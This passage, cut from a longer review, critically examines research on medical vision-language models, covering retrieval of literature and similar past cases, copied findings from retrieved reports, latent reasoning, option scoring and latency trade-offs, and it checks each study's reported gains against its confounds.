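RADAR beat the single agent by 5.8 points on average, the collaborative set-up by 4.6 and the challenger set-up by 5.6. More discussion without new material therefore added about one point at best over the single agent. This is a useful comparison of reasoning with retrieval because the alternatives to RADAR also had the models write much extra text. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because RADAR's agents have different jobs from the debaters. A version of RADAR that wrote the same questions but answered them from memory would have isolated the effect of the search.

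RADAR's gains are also much smaller than the 59 points from cited papers, even though it starts from an expert's description. They are probably a more realistic estimate of how much literature search can help with a hard case, at least for models of that generation.

### A separate search for each possible diagnosis

*Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 104 radiology questions that describe the case in words. In its multi-step system, whose retrieved text also helped a radiologist, one model first reduces the question to its key clinical terms. The system then searches Radiopaedia separately for each of the four answer options, adding details from the case and trying simpler terms or synonyms if it finds too little. It stops after four attempts per option. GPT-4o-mini writes a report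 with the evidence for and against each option, and the model under test reads the report and chooses an answer.

Average accuracy was 67% with a plain prompt, 69% with a single search and 75% with the multi-step system. On 65 questions from a German radiology board exam, the multi-step system raised average accuracy from 81% to 88%.

Part of the six-point gap between the single search and the multi-step system comes from differences other than the extra steps. The single search used up to five keywords from the question, did not use the answer options, and returned three passages. Its prompt also allowed the model to say that it didn't know, which earned no marks. Investigating every option is sensible when a list is provided, but a radiologist with a new scan doesn't have one, and RADAR has to write its own.

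A radiologist judged the retrieved text fully relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, the multi-step system raised the average from 68% to 81%. The overall figures imply a gain of only about three points on the other 56. The same radiologist answered 51% of the questions correctly unaided and 68% with the reports. This suggests that the text contained useful information and did more than prompt the models to think longer. But the radiologist was one of the researchers and, when using the reports, was answering the same questions for a second time.

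GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports for all 25 models, so they received identical evidence. The same arrangement might explain the similar scores in Gu and colleagues' test, and here too the models' scores moved closer together. On the board exam questions, the standard deviation between models fell from 14 points to 8. On the main set, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55% to 71% and Mistral Large from 72% to 81%. Wind and colleagues report minimal changes for the largest models, but while DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 82% to 80%, GPT-5 gained six points and DeepSeek-V3 gained ten. With 104 questions, none of these changes in the largest models is statistically significant, so it's unclear from this study whether strong models benefit.

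By contrast, *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in English and Chinese, found that larger models benefited more from retrieval, which improved results on all its tasks. A large model needs the extra facts less but is better at using them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the questions are and how good the search is.

### Training a model to search while it reads the image

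In every multi-step system so far except MiroFlow, the search begins with words a person wrote. *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Med-RwR, a model trained to write its own queries while it reasons about an image. It writes some reasoning, sends a query, reads the three best matches, and repeats this as needed.

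In one example, the image is a microscope slide of a spleen with a region marked A. The model identified the region as splenic sinusoids, a kind of blood channel, and searched for their function. The top result was about the spleen and was usable, but the second was about the sphenoid sinuses, which are air spaces in the skull.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used reinforcement learning, with rewards for the right format, for the right answer and for queries that match both the image and the medical terms in the reference explanation. Another reward measures whether the retrieved text helped:

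log [P(correct answer | reasoning and retrieved text) / P(correct answer | no retrieval)].

If a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 60%, the reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Wang and colleagues multiply this by five, which gives about 2 points, compared with 5 for a correct answer. A passage that lowers the probability subtracts points, which discourages useless searches.

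The table gives accuracy as a percentage. MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro contain hard questions with images, and ECBench has 824 questions about heart ultrasound. Heart ultrasound made up less than 2% of the training data.

| Version | MedXpertQA | MMMU-Pro (health) | ECBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| Rewards for format and answer only | 25.1 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| All rewards | 27.2 | 43.7 | 51.1 |

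The rewards for good searching were therefore responsible for about half of the total gain on the last two sets. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that could reason but not search, and Med-RwR beat it. It also beat an untrained model with a single search, whether the query was the question, a rewritten question or the model's own caption of the image. (A further step, which looks up a similar image when the model is unsure, added less than a point.)

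Some of these results look better than they should because of the text the model searched. For the first two sets, it searched 58,020 short entries, many of them from explanations of medical exam questions. When it searched about a million PubMed entries instead, its MMMU-Pro score fell from 43.7% to 41.3%. For ECBench, it searched entries from the explanations in echocardiography practice collections. Wang and colleagues built ECBench from three practice books with explained answers, so if the two sources overlap, the model could have found the explanation of the question it was answering. The safer figure to quote for ECBench is the 49.0% accuracy with PubMed, which is still 8.6 points above the untrained model.

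Med-RwR gained less on four of the five common question sets: 1.5 points on SLAKE, 2.3 on VQA-RAD, 5.1 on PathVQA and 0.5 on PMC-VQA. It gained 9.2 points on the fifth, OmniMedVQA. Wang and colleagues suggest the gains were smaller because many questions in these sets can be answered from the image alone.

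## Looking up similar past images and reports

Besides searching the literature with words, a system can use the new scan to search for earlier patients with similar scans. Those patients already have diagnoses, so the system can copy the most common one or give the old cases to a vision-language model along with the new scan.

As in a search for papers, the software compares vectors, which here come from an image encoder. The usual measure of how alike two vectors a and b are is cosine similarity,

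cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each vector had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

The software takes a vote among the few nearest images, weighting each by its similarity. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a chest X-ray have similarities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90, and the first, second and fourth show a pneumothorax. The similarities of those three add up to 2.78 out of a total of 4.60, so pneumothorax wins with 60% of the weighted vote.

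Now suppose another patient has a small pneumothorax, but is too ill to stand and has the X-ray in bed, from a portable machine. The search returns these neighbours:

| Similarity | Machine | Position | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | portable | lying down | no pneumothorax |
| 0.96 | portable | lying down | no pneumothorax |
| 0.96 | portable | lying down | no pneumothorax |
| 0.91 | fixed | upright | pneumothorax |
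| 0.90 | fixed | upright | pneumothorax |

"No pneumothorax" wins with 2.89 out of 4.70, or 61%. The three nearest images match the new one in machine and position, which affect the whole picture, while the thin white line takes up very little of it. Weighting the votes by similarity doesn't help, because the similarities are so close that each vote counts almost equally.

Real encoders have this weakness. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) found that every CT model it tested retrieved matching cases at a rate near chance. It explains that the scanner's maker, the scanning protocol and how much of the body is in view can affect the results more than the disease does, and it recommends keyword searches instead. Encoders are much better at matching anatomy. In *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025), about 92%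 of the top three results had a lesion in the same part of the body as the query.

Some benchmarks can hide the problem. *nnFoundation* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark took its tumour-free and tumour images from different datasets, so a search could tell the two apart by differences unrelated to tumours.

### A vote against a vision-language model

In *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared a plain vote with eleven vision-language models on the same two sets of wound photographs. One set has ten categories, such as burns and pressure wounds, and the other has nine. They did not fine-tune the models. They used a general-purpose image encoder for the search and gave the models either no examples, ten random labelled photographs or the ten nearest ones. The table shows accuracy in per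 cent.

| Method | Ten categories | Nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote of the nearest photographs | 70.8 | 46.7 |
| Best of the 11 models, no examples | 64.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no examples | 58.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, random examples | 63.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, nearest examples | 86.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, near but varied examples | 87.2 | 67.8 |

The vote beat every model that had no examples, but the larger models beat the vote when they received the neighbours, so they were doing more than counting labels. On the first set of 250 test photographs, the vote got 177 right. With the nearest examples, Qwen3.5-27B corrected 45 of the vote's 73 errors and got wrong only 7 of the photographs that the vote had right. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 32.8% with the same neighbours, much worse than the vote. For the last row, the software penalised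 candidates that closely resembled a photograph it had already picked.

All eleven models were small enough to run on a laptop and had thinking turned off, so leading models might well beat the vote unaided. Martvel and colleagues removed mirrored copies but split the photographs at random, so pictures of the same wound could be in both the archive and the test. A wound also tends to fill much of its photograph, which makes similar cases easier to find than when the key detail is a faint line on an X-ray. No one seems to have run a similar test of leading models against a plain vote on X-rays or CT scans yet.

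The closest work is probably *MKG-CARE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained an image classifier that consults similar past cases and the symptoms linked to them. On five sets of ultrasound, skin, endoscopy and eye images, it beat the best of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-plus by 2 to 12 points. However, the classifier it was built on, which uses no past cases, already beat all three models on three of the sets. Removing most of the case-based components lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points on endoscopy images and 2.8 on eye photographs. Most of the advantage over the general models therefore came from training on the task.

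### Training the search and the model together

A general encoder cannot distinguish the resemblances that matter for a diagnosis from those that don't. Mazor and Hope (2025), in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, trained the search to favour cases that help a vision-language model answer correctly. They first fine-tuned the model to answer questions when given retrieved images and their captions or reports, then froze it and adjusted the search. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 with case A and 0.2 with case B, training moves the search towards weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

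For a new patient, the system retrieves four cases from about two million in published papers and hospital records. The model answers once with each case, and the system combines the answers:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | image, question, case k) × weight of case k.

On five classification tasks, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 59% after fine-tuning without retrieval, 64% with standard retrieval and 67% with the trained search. Pixtral-12B averaged 61%, 64% and 67%. Training the search added about 3 points for both models, roughly as much as standard retrieval had added for Pixtral. Neither the models nor the search had medical pre-training.

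Mazor and Hope also looked at images for which the four cases led the model to different answers. In one example, the search retrieved an image of a lesion for a breast ultrasound without cancer, and the model then diagnosed cancer. Images with differing answers made up 3% to 93% of the total, depending on the task and the model. With standard retrieval, Qwen2-VL averaged 45% on these images and 70% on the rest. Training the search raised its average on these images to 58% and left its average on the rest unchanged.

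That 13-point gain comes partly from very few images. The breast ultrasound test has 156 images, and 3% of them is about five, so the rise from 40% to 80% on that task is a difference of two images. The average gain on the other four tasks is about six points.

Even without retrieved cases, Qwen2-VL scored only 40% on images whose similar past cases disagreed, compared with 64% on the rest. These images therefore seem to be hard anyway, and a hospital could use the disagreement as a signal that a doctor should take a closer look.

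At least one of the four cases often led to the right answer. Picking such a case whenever there was one would have raised the averages to 71% and 73%. These figures overstate the possible gain, because when answers to a yes/no question disagree, one of them has to be right. When Mazor and Hope asked OpenAI's o3 to pick the most informative case, the result was no better than combining all four.

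### Better cases or more training?

Training with retrieved cases may help a model even when the cases it is later given are useless. Mazor and Hope tested this by giving their trained models random cases. Averaged over four tasks, the full system beat fine-tuning without retrieval by about 5.5 points with Qwen2-VL, and random cases preserved about three of those points. With Pixtral, the full gain was about five points, and random cases preserved less than one. So most of Qwen2-VL's improvement came from the training, while most of Pixtral's depended on finding the right cases. The wound experiment isolates the effect of finding the right cases more clearly because the researchers did not fine-tune the models. Ten random photographs added 5.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B on the first set, and choosing the nearest ten instead added another 22.4.

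The distinction matters most in *HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which searches 2.7 million image–report pairs with the patient's image and also writes text queries for papers, textbooks, guidelines and other sources. It raised Lingshu-7B's average accuracy from 68.34% to 79.77% across three sets of questions on radiology, eye and pathology images. The table shows the results for other versions.

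| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Lingshu-7B | 68.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no retrieval | 73.67 |
| HeteroRAG with reports but no documents | 69.06 |
| HeteroRAG with documents but no reports | 73.13 |
| HeteroRAG with both | 79.77 |
| HeteroRAG after training, with retrieval off | 68.25 |

With reports alone, the system scored less than a point higher than the original model and lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding reports when the system also had the documents raised its score by 6.6 points. Chen and colleagues designed the system to use both, so it may do badly when either is missing, and the table doesn't show how much reports would help a system designed around them.

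More than two-thirds of the overall gain came from the pathology set, where accuracy rose from 49.3% to 72.9%. On the same questions, a different method of choosing output tokens reached 66.8% without retrieval or extra training. The original model must have been answering those questions well below its ability, so the 11-point average gain overstates the benefit of retrieval.

Adding the images that belonged to the retrieved reports lowered the average slightly, to 78.56%. Blurring them raised it to 78.92%, and blacking them out raised it to 79.14%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the images mostly repeat information in the reports and interfere. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show no sign of a benefit. In the wound experiment, by contrast, the old photographs came with only a label, so the model had to get any other information from the pictures themselves.

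### Findings from another patient's report

Retrieved reports also describe things that are true only of the earlier patient. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often such details end up in a new report. They had LLaVA-1.5, a general model from 2023, write reports on 100 chest X-rays from either the image alone or the image plus the reports on the three most similar X-rays in an archive of 400 from other patients. A program marked which of 14 conditions each report mentioned as present. The researchers counted a finding as retrieval-induced if it was in the new report and a retrieved one, but not in the radiologist's report on the patient.

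With retrieval, 76% of the new reports contained at least one such finding. Some overlap would happen by chance, so Idoko and colleagues also compared the reports written without retrieval with the old reports the model would have received. The figure was 18%, which leaves 58 percentage points that chance doesn't explain. The wording is even clearer evidence of copying. In 95% of the reports written with retrieval, at least eight consecutive words matched a retrieved report and did not appear in the radiologist's. No report written from the image alone contained such a passage. The copied text included the position of a catheter and the statement that the "right breast is absent".

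Retrieval also helped. In 55 of the 100 cases, the model included a correct finding that it had missed when working from the image alone. The F1 score, which rewards true findings and penalises false ones, doubled from 0.20 to 0.40. Judged by this score alone, the system would look successful.

Healthy patients were at particular risk, because 24 of the 28 normal X-rays (86%) brought up at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the encoder matching anatomy and the way the image was taken instead of disease. The make-up of the archive probably matters as much. Of the 100 test X-rays, 72 were abnormal. If the archive has the same mix, few of its reports are normal, and three picked at random would include an abnormal one about 98% of the time, so the search was only slightly better than random at finding normal cases.

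Discarding the less similar cases would not have helped, because the average similarity of the top result was almost the same when retrieval introduced an unsupported finding (0.944) as when it did not (0.941). In a simulation, a filter that kept an old report only if its findings overlapped enough with the patient's did better, removing 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text without reducing its coverage of the true ones. But the researchers gave this filter the patient's true findings, and they did not generate new reports with it. When they replaced the true findings with the model's own reading of the X-ray, coverage fell from 60% to 16%. A working filter would need a good classifier to read the X-ray first, and a system with such a classifier has less need of the old reports.

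Training can reduce copying, at least for short answers. Chen and colleagues swapped patients' images for unrelated ones and identified the questions that their model still answered correctly, which meant that it was relying on the retrieved text. After they trained it to disfavour those answers, it relied on the text alone less often. A better search should also help. Given a radiology image, their encoder ranked the matching report in the top five 79% of the time, compared with 30% for BiomedCLIP, the encoder that Idoko and colleagues used. However, an encoder that is better at finding an image's own report may not be better at finding other patients with the same disease. A newer model than LLaVA-1.5 might also copy less even without these changes.

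### Comparing with a healthy patient

A system can avoid attributing another patient's disease to the current patient by retrieving only healthy images. *See-in-Pairs* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a healthy reference image next to the patient's and asked them to compare the two, as doctors sometimes do. Without further training, the results were mixed. For pneumonia, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class, where 50% is chance on a yes/no task) rose from 55.3% to 58.4% in Qwen-VL but fell from 69.3% to 61.8% in NVILA, a model with medical training.

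Comparing images with healthy ones helped more reliably after fine-tuning. On average over six tasks, models trained on pairs with a randomly chosen healthy image beat models trained on single images by 6.8 points for Qwen-VL, 5.6 for Phi-3 and 4.9 for NVILA. The gains were larger for skin and eye diseases than for chest X-rays, where NVILA improved by less than a point.

The choice of healthy reference image hardly affected the models' scores. For pneumonia, Qwen-VL scored 68.7% with a random image, 68.9% with one matched for sex and type of view, 68.4% with one from another hospital and 69.1% with the most similar one. The reference image evidently works as a general standard of what is normal, and a hospital could use one without running a search.

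### When a past case is evidence

A retrieved case is evidence for a diagnosis if the search is more likely to return such a case for patients who have that diagnosis than for patients who don't. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have a pneumothorax, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the nearest stored image shows a pneumothorax for 60% of the patients who have one and 15% of those who don't. If a new patient's nearest image shows a pneumothorax, the odds are multiplied by 60/15, or 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 50%. If the two percentages were the same, the probability would stay at 20%, however similar the images looked.

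A hospital can measure these percentages by running the search on old X-rays with known diagnoses and counting only neighbours from other patients. It should also repeat the count within groups that share a machine and a position. Patients X-rayed in bed are often sicker, so a match on position alone can be some evidence of the diagnosis. But the doctor already knows that the patient is in bed, and the match adds nothing about the lung. Five such neighbours also don't count as five separate pieces of evidence if they all came up for the same reason.

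Rare diseases are a problem even for a good search. If an archive contains only two cases of nail–patella syndrome, and a search returns both along with three cases that share another diagnosis, a vote that weights the five roughly equally will pick the other diagnosis. A model that reads the two reports might still recognise the disease. A past case with the right diagnosis is evidence only for what the disease causes. The earlier patient may also have had a catheter, operations or other illnesses, and the new report should mention such things only if the new patient's image or records show them.

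## Waiting time, and models that answer without writing out their reasoning

Retrieval and written reasoning both add to the time a doctor waits for an answer. A model reads an image and a question in a single pass, but it has to run its network again for every token it writes. So, roughly,

latency ≈ time to read the input + number of written tokens × time per token.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built PMC-VQA, published timings in *MedJev* that allow a rough estimate of reading and writing time. On one graphics processor, with thinking off, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 208 milliseconds to classify a skin photograph, writing four tokens. It took 361 milliseconds to answer a PMC-VQA question, writing eight. The four extra tokens therefore took about 38 milliseconds each, which leaves about 55 milliseconds for reading. By this estimate, a ten-token answer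 should take 435 milliseconds; one that the researchers timed took 408. A reasoning trace of 500 tokens would take about 19 seconds.

A model's reading time depends mostly on the amount of input. The researchers' own model, MedJev, writes no tokens. Its median time was between 62 and 72 milliseconds on questions with one image, and 207 milliseconds on MedThinkVQA, whose cases average eight images.

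A model with a low average time can still take much longer on some cases. On MedThinkVQA, Qwen3.5-4B had a median time of 0.35 seconds, but at least one case in 20 took more than 20 seconds, and the slowest 1% took about 28 seconds or more. These slow cases raised the mean to 1.84 seconds. The model's median answer was four tokens long, so in the slow cases it had probably started writing an explanation. On one PMC-VQA question, it wrote 1,024 tokens without choosing an option. If 5% of cases take more than 20 seconds, a doctor who reviews 20 cases has a 64% chance of getting at least one that slow. In a queue, a slow case also delays every case behind it.

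### Reasoning in internal states

A model can also take extra steps without writing them down. To pick each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and converts it into probabilities for the next token. Picking one token discards most of the detail in the hidden state. In latent reasoning, the model skips the conversion and uses the hidden state as the next input.

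Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, built a model that does this for up to four steps:

z₁ = f(z₀), z₂ = f(z₁), z₃ = f(z₂), z₄ = f(z₃).

Here z₀ is the hidden state after the model has read the image and the question, and f is one pass through the language model, which can still use the image, the question and the earlier states. The model then writes a short answer. Four steps take about as long as generating four tokens, regardless of what the states contain.

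Training on answers alone gives the model little guidance on what to put in these states, so Li and colleagues attached two extra components during training. One learned to reconstruct a sentence of written reasoning from each state. The other learned to predict, from each state, the numerical description that a separate medical encoder gave of the relevant part of the image. The finished model runs without either component. The 61,411 training examples came from two collections of images with outlined organs, tumours and other structures. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning. It could see the outlines but was instructed to write as if it had only the plain image.

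For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same examples to write out its reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows the time per case multiplied by 100. The familiar sets are questions from the two training collections that were not used in training, and the brain scan set has 1,000 private questions.

| Version | Familiar sets | VQA-RAD (closed-ended) | Brain scans | Time per case | 100 cases in sequence |
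|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct answer | 34.0 | 67.6 | 52.6 | 0.286 s | 29 s |
| Thinking version of the base model | 38.4 | 64.5 | 55.3 | 34.1 s | 56 min 50 s |
| Trained to write its reasoning | 67.9 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 20.6 s | 34 min 20 s |
| VITAL | 81.1 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 0.353 s | 35 s |

VITAL was 58 times as fast as the model trained to write out its reasoning and scored 12 to 26 points higher on all three tests. A server could shorten the half-hour wait by processing several cases at once, but the amount of computation would still be much higher.

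The 20.6 seconds is surprisingly long, though. The training examples had one to four reasoning steps of about a sentence each, and at 38 milliseconds per token, 100 tokens take about four seconds. The model's output may have been much longer than those examples, or the software may have been slow. VITAL would still be about ten times as fast as a model that took four seconds.

Li and colleagues credit the gain in accuracy to their framework as a whole, since both models trained on the same examples. But the written-reasoning model trained without VITAL's second component, which is tied to the relevant part of the image. A version of VITAL without that component is a fairer comparison. It scored 52.3% on the familiar sets, 16 points below the written-reasoning model; 62.1% on VQA-RAD, about equal; and 64.1% on the brain scans, ten points higher. Much of VITAL's advantage therefore comes from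 the image-related training, and the written-reasoning model might also have improved with it.

It is also unclear how much either kind of reasoning adds to a direct answer after the same training. Li and colleagues report scores of 45.5%, 58.3% and 56.6% on the three tests for a model trained to answer directly, but they report the same scores for a version of VITAL that takes internal steps without either training component. Elsewhere, they report 41.5%, 69.6% and 63.8% for a version with no internal steps. VITAL itself scores well above both sets of figures, but the measured effect of written reasoning depends on which set is used. Training the model to write its reasoning made it four points better on VQA-RAD than training it to answer directly by the first set, and seven points worse by the second.

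Many of the training questions ask which organ an image shows or where it lies, so scores on the familiar sets are weak evidence of diagnostic ability. On VQA-RAD, VITAL scored lower than GPT-5.4 (81.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (77.3%), neither of which had this training.

In *MedSynapse-V* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small module produces a set of internal vectors from the image and question, and the software inserts them just before the answer. During training, an encoder specialised in anatomy first supplies the vectors, and training rewards the model when blanking out the key region of the image makes its output less probable. The small module then learns to imitate the encoder, which the finished model no longer needs. Zhu and colleagues report higher accuracy than models that write out their reasoning, with little more computation than an ordinary vision-language model needs.

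### Scoring a list of diagnoses

MedJev processes the images, the question and every candidate answer in one pass, without writing even a short answer. A marker token follows each candidate, and a decision marker comes at the end of the input. The hidden state at each candidate's marker reflects the images, the question, that candidate and any before it, while the state at the decision marker reflects the whole input.

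The model then measures how well each candidate's marker matches the decision marker. Language models already have a mechanism for this, since attention works by comparing a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others. MedJev takes the query q from the decision marker and a key kᵢ from each candidate, and computes

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d + correction,

where d is the length of the vectors. (The model averages the first term over several pairs of vectors.) The correction comes from a small network that starts at zero and learns during training. An exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities:

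pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

If "pneumothorax" scores 1.2 and "no pneumothorax" scores 0.4, their probabilities are 69% and 31%. Zhang and colleagues built MedJev from Qwen3.5-4B and compared the two models on four test sets.

| Test set | Qwen3.5-4B accuracy (%) | MedJev accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-4B mean time (ms) | MedJev mean time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions, 7 options) | 58.4 | 68.4 | 257 | 73 |
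| PneumoniaMNIST (children's chest X-rays, 2 options) | 92.8 | 94.2 | 267 | 65 |
| MedThinkVQA (5 options) | 36.4 | 51.9 | 1,843 | 251 |
| PMC-VQA (4 options) | 57.0 | 61.7 | 373 | 65 |
| Average | 61.13 | 69.06 | 685 | 113 |

For 100 cases in sequence, the averages come to 69 seconds and 11 seconds. Almost all of the saving comes from not generating text. Zhang and colleagues also removed eight of the model's 32 layers and most of another, but that saved only about 16 milliseconds per case. MedJev's slowest cases are much faster too, and 99% of the MedThinkVQA cases they timed took about 0.6 seconds or less. This is partly because each case is limited to 4,096 visual tokens, which allows about 500 per image in a case with eight images and fewer than 90 per image in the largest case, which has 47.

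The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute, because the two models were trained differently. MedJev was trained on 174,360 examples from the training portions of the same four datasets, while Qwen3.5-4B was used as its developer released it, with thinking off. Zhang and colleagues credit both the speed and the accuracy to removing the written answer, but training on that many similar questions would probably have improved the original model too. They did not compare MedJev with a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on the same examples to write its answer as a single letter. Some of the original model's errors were also formatting errors, because an answer that named none of the options counted as wrong.

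Their tests of other models suggest that removing the text doesn't raise accuracy by itself. Six other models that score options without writing averaged between 45% and 58% on the four sets. Two of the six are based on Qwen3.5-9B, so they can be compared with it more closely. On the three sets with one image per question, both averaged about 66%, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged 70.5% when it wrote its answers. Changing how MedJev computes its scores changed its average by less than half a point. Training is therefore the most likely source of most of the eight points.

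About 60% of the skin lesion test images show an ordinary mole, so always answering "mole" would score higher than the original model and come within about eight points of MedJev. MedJev is more useful than this comparison suggests, because it detected 146 of 171 melanomas. However, it also labelled a quarter of the moles as melanoma.

### Reading the answer from a model's activations

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) asked whether a model that writes a wrong answer may still have computed the right one. They left each vision-language model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its hidden states, using the linear probing method that Jeddi and colleagues applied to vision encoders. The classifier takes the hidden state at the last input token, before the model has written anything, and predicts which option is correct. It had 820 to 1,000 labelled examples from each dataset.

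For Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifier was right on 86.2% of PathVQA questions, while the model's written answers were right on 58.6%. The gap was smaller on SLAKE (84.1% against 76.6%) and on VQA-RAD (75.3% against 69.6%). Small models also gained, with InternVL3-1B's average accuracy rising from 67.8% for written answers to 79.3% with the classifier.

In some cases, the written explanation seems to have led the model to the wrong answer. Asked a yes-or-no question about a pathology image, one model correctly described a lobed mass with a bluish, cartilage-like colour. It then decided that this was typical of a cartilage tumour and answered "yes", while the classifier correctly answered "no".

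But the classifier, unlike the model, had been trained on labelled questions. A classifier can learn which answers a dataset favours for each kind of question without learning anything about the image. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the images with black ones and retrained the classifier, it still scored 68.4% on VQA-RAD, about a point below Qwen3-VL-8B's written answers with the real images. They report this check for SLAKE and VQA-RAD, but not for PathVQA, where the gap was largest. The classifiers also transferred badly between datasets. One trained on PathVQA with the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B scored 56.6% on SLAKE, where the model's written answers scored 77.8%.

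Two further experiments help separate the effect of writing from the effect of training. In the first, the researchers compared the probabilities that three models gave to each option, without any written output or further training. This raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%, and the trained classifier raised it to 78.6%. Avoiding free text therefore added about five points, and the other 14 came from the labelled examples and direct access to hidden states. In the second, they fine-tuned two models on each dataset's full training portion. The classifier was still more accurate on SLAKE (84.7% to 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% to 59.5%), but the large gap on PathVQA disappeared. Some correct answers therefore seem to get lost between the hidden states and the text, though far fewer than the initial comparison suggests.

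Written answers did better than the classifiers on some questions. One model correctly stated in a single sentence that an image showed lung tissue, which the classifier missed. Another model listed thickened walls, scarring and enlarged chambers in a heart, and correctly concluded that the heart was failing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that a simple classifier working from one layer can't combine several features into a diagnosis like this. That could explain the heart case but not the lung case, which didn't require combining features. On other questions both methods failed. Two models overlooked the bright rings around lesions on a brain scan, and so did the classifiers trained on their hidden states, which suggests that the models had not detected the rings at all.

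### What a search costs

The time a search takes depends mostly on what the system does with the results. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, timed each stage of MedVRAG, a system that searches about 350,000 page images from medical articles. MedVRAG answers exam questions that have no patient image, so the times are only a guide to how long retrieval would take in diagnosis.

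| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding 2,000 candidate pages | under 0.03 s |
| Ranking them by their summaries with a language model | 3.8 s |
| Reading the best ten pages and reasoning about them | 12.1 s |
| One round in total | 15.9 s |

The search itself is fast because the system first compares the question with only a few precomputed vectors per page. After each round, the model either answers or writes a better query, for up to three rounds. All three together take 47.8 seconds. The model answered 61.4% of the questions after one round, 24.8% after two and 13.8% after three, so the average is about 24 seconds, or 40 minutes for 100 questions in sequence. On one set of exam questions, the second round corrected 7.6% of the errors left by the first, and the third corrected another 2.5%. Stopping after two rounds would cut the longest wait to about 32 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

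These timings come from four powerful graphics processors, so a hospital with one would probably wait longer. A system that finds similar past images and either takes a vote or shows the old cases to the doctor skips the two slow stages and should need well under a second. If it shows the cases, though, the doctor has to spend time reading them.

### When seconds matter

A fast answer matters most when the doctor can still act on it during the examination. In a colonoscopy, the camera moves on within a second or two, so a warning about a polyp that arrives 20 seconds later may refer to a part of the bowel that is no longer in view. Someone doing an ultrasound can tilt the probe for a better view if the answer comes while the probe is still in place. A model that writes a long trace is too slow to follow the camera, but one that answers in 113 milliseconds could process about nine images a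 second, which is enough if the camera moves slowly, though not enough to process every frame of the video.

Most X-rays and CT scans wait in a queue before a radiologist opens them. The software can start as soon as a scan arrives, so the radiologist doesn't notice the delay if the queue is longer than half a minute. Even in an emergency such as a suspected stroke, where minutes matter, 20 seconds is short compared with the time needed to move the patient and do the scan. The delay becomes a nuisance when the doctor asks follow-up questions, because each one adds another wait. For queued and emergency scans, cost is a stronger reason than waiting time to use faster models, because a hospital that processes thousands of scans a day pays for every second of computing.

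### What a fast answer leaves out

A model like MedJev can only choose from the list it receives. If a child's chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax and the options are "normal" and "pneumonia", the two probabilities will still add up to 100%, and one of them may be high. A hospital could add "none of these", but the model would need training on cases where that is the right answer. Listing every disease would be slow and make the choice much harder. Someone also has to write the list, which may be harder than choosing from it, since GPT-5.2 did far worse on the Eurorad cases when it had to name the disease without options.

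The order of the list can also change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, MedJev's accuracy on MedThinkVQA fell by only about two points, but about 13% of its previously correct answers became wrong, while some of its wrong answers became correct. A doctor who saw only one order would not know that another could change the answer.

MedJev gives a probability for each option instead of reasons, and a hospital could use these probabilities to decide when to involve a doctor. MedJev answered 62.3% of all the test questions correctly, but it was right on 92.7% of the 14.4% where it was most confident. If a hospital accepted only those answers and sent the other questions to a system that takes 20 seconds, the average time would fall only to about 17 seconds. A lower confidence threshold would save more time but accept more wrong answers. Because 92% of the test questions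 come from PMC-VQA, a hospital would have to set the threshold again using data from its own patients.

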